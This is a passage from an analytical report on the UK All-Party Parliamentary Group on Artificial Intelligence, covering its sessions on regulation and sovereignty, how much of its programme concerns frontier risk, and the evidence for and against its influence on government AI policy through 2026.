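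He wanted governments to regulate applications that affect people's lives and leave research alone. He thought restrictions on research would stop scientists exchanging work, destroy open-source development and favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Neither account of the session records anyone raising the usual objection to open models, which is that developers cannot recall a dangerous one after others have copied it.

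Parliamentarians also asked the speakers directly whether the UK needed an AI bill. CMS recorded four answers:

- LeCun would support one to speed up progress, for example on infrastructure, but thought that regulating the technology itself would be harmful.
- De Caux preferred rules for each sector.
- Kendon thought it too early, because experts still had to work out standards and ways to verify systems.
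- Van der Schaar wanted regulators to understand the technology fully and advised copying neither the US nor the EU.

These answers and Bhatti's make up the main case the group has heard against early legislation. The case is that compliance costs could deter investment and hurt small companies most, and that a law written around today's models could soon be out of date. Neither Bhatti nor LeCun gave the group figures for the effect on investment. The second argument is stronger against a broad statute that defines particular technologies than against Clement-Jones's bill, because a duty to assess automated decisions about people can apply to whatever system a public body uses. LeCun's own rule, to regulate uses that affect people's lives, would seem to allow such a bill.

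Van der Schaar's evidence supports a similar view. She criticised approving medical AI only once, as if it were a device that never changes, and recommended monitoring and auditing it after it goes into use, which would make regulation more continuous.

APPG AI's brief suggests more agreement at the meeting. Its findings say "most speakers" saw superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks) as longer-term concerns, and caution against letting speculative risks distract from present needs. CMS recorded only LeCun playing down superintelligence, and the other four speakers' printed statements do not mention it. The brief includes LeCun's answer on how to regulate AI, but not the exchange about protecting the human race or the four replies on an AI bill.

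The programme listed harder questions than the witnesses answered. These included what frameworks could "evaluate, align, and safely deploy" increasingly general systems, how countries should jointly oversee frontier models, and who should be accountable when AI agents take actions instead of just producing outputs. De Caux and van der Schaar discussed agents in some detail, but no printed statement covers AGI alignment, which means making such a system pursue the goals people intend. Nobody from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on questions like these, gave evidence.

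### Dependence on American companies

The group returned to the power of a few AI companies on 18 May 2026, at a session on technology sovereignty. The worry there was that Britain could lose access to advanced AI or become locked into foreign suppliers. The group asked about US control of computing power, cloud services, capital and foundation models (the large models on which other companies build products). It also asked which parts of this supply chain the UK should own, whether open-source models could reduce its dependence, and whether British regulation was "too vague" compared with the EU's AI Act.

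Clement-Jones chaired the session. Christian de Vartavan, the head of a blockchain consultancy and an associate of the group, wrote in the Lib Dem Voice article *Time for the UK to engage with Europe on AI sovereignty* that the session had confronted a "stark reality" of over-dependence on American AI. One speaker, Josephine Kant, came from the government's new sovereign AI fund. De Vartavan's own conclusion was that the UK should work more closely with European countries, and he cited Poland's national language model. He did not attribute this view to the group or its co-chair.

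Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield told the group about the government's AI Skills Hub. According to the university's *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty*, the government had put £4.1 million into the hub, which launched with 595 courses. Skills England, the government's skills agency, had benchmarked only 14 of them, all foundation courses from US providers. Oman said small businesses in her region felt alienated by the sovereignty programme, and argued that public understanding of AI mattered as well as infrastructure.

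Clement-Jones took part in a discussion of the same subject in July 2026, when Oxford researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) includes a photograph of him talking to two academics at the event but does not quote him. The group is not known to have issued a collective statement on frontier AI in the second half of 2026.

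### How much of the programme concerns severe risks

The titles of the group's sessions roughly indicate its priorities. The table sorts 22 of them by main subject. The first column covers the white paper session, five events in 2025 and the nine in the 2026 programme, including joint events. The 2025 events include one described in APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) and one on mental health that CMS attended in November. The second column covers the 2027 programme.

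| Main subject of the title | February 2024 to November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services, health, welfare and education | 3 | 1 |
| Growth, industry and infrastructure | 2 | 1 |
| Regulation, privacy and consumer protection | 4 | 0 |
| Defence, security and international position | 4 | 1 |
| Young people, inequality, personal autonomy and the environment | 1 | 3 |
| Future technologies and hardware | 1 | 1 |
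| Severe risks from frontier models | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 7 |

The list for 2024 and 2025 is incomplete, and published accounts confirm only eight of the fifteen events in the first column. Some titles could fit in more than one row. The session on autonomous vehicles, for example, counts as regulation here because its title refers to legal and ethical frameworks. Reclassifying such titles would not change the bottom row, since none is about catastrophic misuse, loss of control or the safety testing of frontier models.

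These risks get more attention than the session titles suggest. The January 2026 session included AGI, and the agenda for the defence session planned for September 2027 includes autonomous weapons and human oversight. Jobs and skills also come up more often as questions within sessions than as titles. Severe risk from frontier models is still a minor part of the programme. The group names "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" as one of its key areas, but has not scheduled a session on it for 2026 or 2027.

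## How much influence the group has had on UK policy

On its website, the Big Innovation Centre describes the APPG AI as Parliament's "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI. The group is slightly more cautious in its autumn 2024 brochure (APPG AI, 2024) and its latest programme brochure (APPG AI), where it says it "functions as" that voice. The University of Sheffield repeated the claim when one of its professors joined the Advisory Board. All three sources have an interest in the group's standing.

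Several select committees and other APPGs also work on AI. In 2023 the APPG on Data Analytics held an inquiry into how to regulate AI. Its leaders were the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner, Tim Clement-Jones and Lord Holmes of Richmond, according to Policy Connect's *Parliamentarians set out proposals for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Clement-Jones and Holmes were officers of the APPG AI at the time, but they took their proposals on AI regulation through this other group.

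The APPG AI has been more permanent than the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the House of Lords appointed in 2017 for a single inquiry. The group has continued through three general elections, though it had to form again after each one. But the Commons has permanent committees that examine government departments, and some of them cover AI.

"Authoritative" is harder to judge, because a group without formal powers could still carry weight with ministers. Four kinds of evidence would support the claim:

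- government papers or select committee reports that rely on the group's work
- a policy that matches one of its recommendations and has no likelier source
- an officer who took one of its positions into government
- a law that it had backed as a bill

### Mentions in official documents

In September 2026, when AI was near the top of the government's agenda, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI and human rights that listed important parliamentary work in related fields. It named the Lords Select Committee on AI, the Lords committees on justice and on AI weapons, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It did not name the APPG AI, but it was listing official committees, so the omission proves little about the group's influence.

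The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new policy on advanced AI on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the text of the announcement, mentions his conversations with the AI Security Institute and with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but does not mention the group.

People connected with the group have given evidence to official inquiries. Professor David Leslie, a member of its Advisory Board, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025. The committee listed him under his academic posts, which would have qualified him as a witness without his connection to the group.

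A fair count of mentions of the group would have to cover Hansard and government papers back to 2017. It would still be an imperfect measure of influence, because ministers sometimes mention a group out of courtesy and civil servants can use an idea without recording where they heard it.

### The 2017 findings and the policies of 2018

The group had its best opportunity to influence policy in its first year, when the government was designing its first institutions for AI. The group published its findings in December 2017, and in April 2018 the government published the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry on investment, skills and data. The findings and the deal overlap considerably. For example, the group wanted 5G and full-fibre coverage in every region and more teaching about AI, and the deal covered digital infrastructure and skills.

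The dates are evidence against the group's influence. In its industrial strategy of 27 November 2017, the government had already committed public money to 5G and full fibre and announced an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When the group asked in December for a minister to coordinate the new AI bodies, it was responding to decisions the government had already made.

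Much more of the Sector Deal came from a review by the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, which ministers commissioned and which was published in October 2017. Hall and Pesenti proposed an AI Council, more postgraduate places in AI, and "data trusts" (agreed arrangements for sharing data). The deal included all three, and the government said in it that it was building on their review.

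The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was also a poor match for what the group wanted. The group had called for audits of algorithms, but the Centre was an advisory body with no power to audit anyone. The Centre also had an earlier source in the Conservative manifesto of May 2017, which promised an expert commission on data use and ethics only two months after the group's first evidence session.

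The group's sessions earlier in 2017 may have helped ideas spread among officials and advisers, but the dates and wording are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

The Lords Select Committee on AI could also claim credit for influencing policy, though not for the Sector Deal, which came only ten days after the committee's report. Ministers had to reply to the committee, but not to the APPG AI. They replied to its first report, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* shows that they also replied to a second, *No Room for Complacency*, which came from a follow-up inquiry. Clement-Jones chaired the select committee while co-chairing the APPG AI, which sent the committee a submission. Ideas could easily have passed between the two, and nobody can now separate their effects on policy.

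Of the group's proposals, the one the government has matched most closely is its 2017 recommendation for "a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office". Eight and a half years later, on 20 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend cabinet, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted. There is no sign that the new prime minister, Burnham, got the idea from the group. Narayan had already held a more junior AI post in the former science department, and Burnham wanted to make AI a priority, so he had an obvious reason to bring the job closer to the centre of government.

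### Officers who became ministers

At least three former officers of the group later joined the government. The table takes their dates as officers from Parallel Parliament.

| Officer | Time as an officer | First government post afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Viscount Camrose, Conservative | Listed on one date only, 22 February 2023 | Junior technology minister responsible for AI, March 2023 |
| Darren Jones, Labour | February 2020 to January 2023 | Chief Secretary to the Treasury, July 2024 |
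| Justin Madders, Labour | November 2018 to December 2023 | Employment rights minister, July 2024 |

Of the three, only Camrose had a job that was mainly about AI, and he had the shortest connection with the group. He became a minister about two weeks after the register recorded him as a vice-chair. The group had no position on an AI law, so he can hardly have taken one from it into government.

Jones was an officer for almost three years and may well have learned from the sessions. But he left the group eighteen months before he became a minister, and his first post was about public spending. Madders stayed longer, and his ministerial job touched on AI in the workplace. Neither career is evidence of the group's influence, since an ambitious MP interested in technology might join an APPG on AI and later become a minister without one causing the other.

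The group's current membership includes some well-placed backbenchers. Five of the eleven members of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are on the APPG AI's June 2026 list: the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, and Dan Aldridge, Sarah Edwards, Alison Griffiths and Leigh Ingham. The group's 32 MPs, counting officers, make up about 5% of the Commons, so eleven MPs picked at random would probably include one of them or none. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has only one, the Liberal Democrat Tom Gordon, among its twelve members.

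The group could plausibly have influence through this overlap, because what members hear at its sessions could affect the questions they ask in committee. The overlap could equally mean that MPs interested in technology tend to join both. The membership lists do not show which membership came first, or how often the five attend.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes became a vice-chair of the APPG AI in November 2018. He first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks before he left that post in the clear-out of officers. The bill would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators, and would have required businesses using AI to appoint someone responsible for its safe and ethical use.

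At the second reading in March 2024, Camrose answered for the government and did not support the bill. Both he and the bill's sponsor were former vice-chairs of the group. The Lords passed the bill in May, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records only the formal first reading, at which he declared his technology interests, including advising a company called Socially Recruited. The bill did not become law before the session ended.

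The APPG AI is not known to have backed either version of Holmes's bill, and by June 2026 its published list of officers and members no longer included him. If the bill grew out of any APPG, it was more likely the one on Data Analytics. Holmes helped to lead that group's inquiry, which produced a report on AI regulation five months before he first introduced the bill. Even this link is weak, because *An Ethical AI Future* (Muirhead, 2023) gave the views of its author and the think tank Policy Connect, and warned that contributors did not necessarily share them.

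### How select committees compare

The Joint Committee on Human Rights investigated AI on a scale that the APPG AI could not match. After opening its inquiry in July 2025, the committee received more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions, and questioned the AI minister, regulators and large technology companies. The APPG AI usually covers a subject in one meeting of about ninety minutes.

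The committee published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, calling for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong penalties for organisations that damage human rights through AI. It also wanted to stop large developers passing legal liability to the businesses that use their systems. Alex Sobel, its Labour chair, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose".

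The government had two months to reply and missed the deadline of 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Campaigners complained to Burnham in a letter three days later. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government replied on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. The letter's statement that there had been no response was therefore out of date when Open Rights Group reproduced it on 1 December in *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

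The committee has received an answer but not yet the bill it wanted. Formal powers do not guarantee influence, but they oblige ministers to set out their position, so outsiders can see whether a recommendation succeeded. The government does not have to reply to the APPG AI's action points, so they can fail without anyone noticing.

Ministers also respond to select committees between reports. Byrne's committee wrote to the AI minister on 16 September, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 13 October the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic,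 Meta and Google DeepMind. None of the APPG AI sessions described in the group's recent briefs included so many frontier AI developers.

The committee's first report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release, and cannot make developers report incidents or halt a dangerous deployment. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary co-operation.

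### The government's current plans

Twelve days after that report, Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. The transcript, Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows him reading from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham said that humans must always remain in control of AI, and set out four principles:

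- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

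Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and the government has set no timetable for domestic legislation, Business Quarter reported. The government does plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham accepted that this bill would not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

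Other parliamentarians want tighter rules on AI. In September, over 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but it said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go. On 4 December, the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (Politics Home, 2026, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*).

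Burnham's announcement also shows how difficult it is for anyone to prove influence. Byrne told him at the hearing that the four principles "echo" those in the recent report by Byrne's committee. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) went further and wrote that the report contained many of the principles "the PM picked up today". But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

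The case for the APPG AI's influence is weaker. Two of its speakers, Zoe Webster and Bob De Caux, had called for incident reporting before Burnham made it part of his second principle. But by November 2026 Byrne's committee was also asking for it, and the prime minister had much more direct sources of advice than an APPG's published briefs.

### The case for informal influence

A defender of the group could argue that all these tests measure the wrong thing. In its latest programme, APPG AI describes its meetings as "designed to inform parliamentarians and guide policy decisions". Informing parliamentarians is a much more modest aim than guiding policy, and success at it would leave little evidence. An MP who understands a technology better may ask a sharper question in committee or drop a bad amendment without mentioning where the knowledge came from.

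Parliament needed such a forum. When the Conservative MP Matt Warman opened a Commons debate on AI in 2023, he called it extraordinary that MPs had not already held a general debate on "the issue of our age", according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debate*. The APPG AI had been meeting for six years by then, so members could learn about AI there without waiting for the government or a committee to find time for it.

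The group can also bring in people its members might not otherwise meet. The APPG AI transcript of the white paper session shows that the minister, Saqib Bhatti, kept his position but had to defend it to people who knew the subject well.

This is the most convincing argument for the group, but it depends on parliamentarians attending the sessions. The group photograph from the January 2025 session shows only four of them, all of whom have held posts in the group. Others may have been in the room or left early, and attendance lists would show how many came. It would be even more useful to have a member outside the leadership describe a question, amendment or vote that a session had changed.
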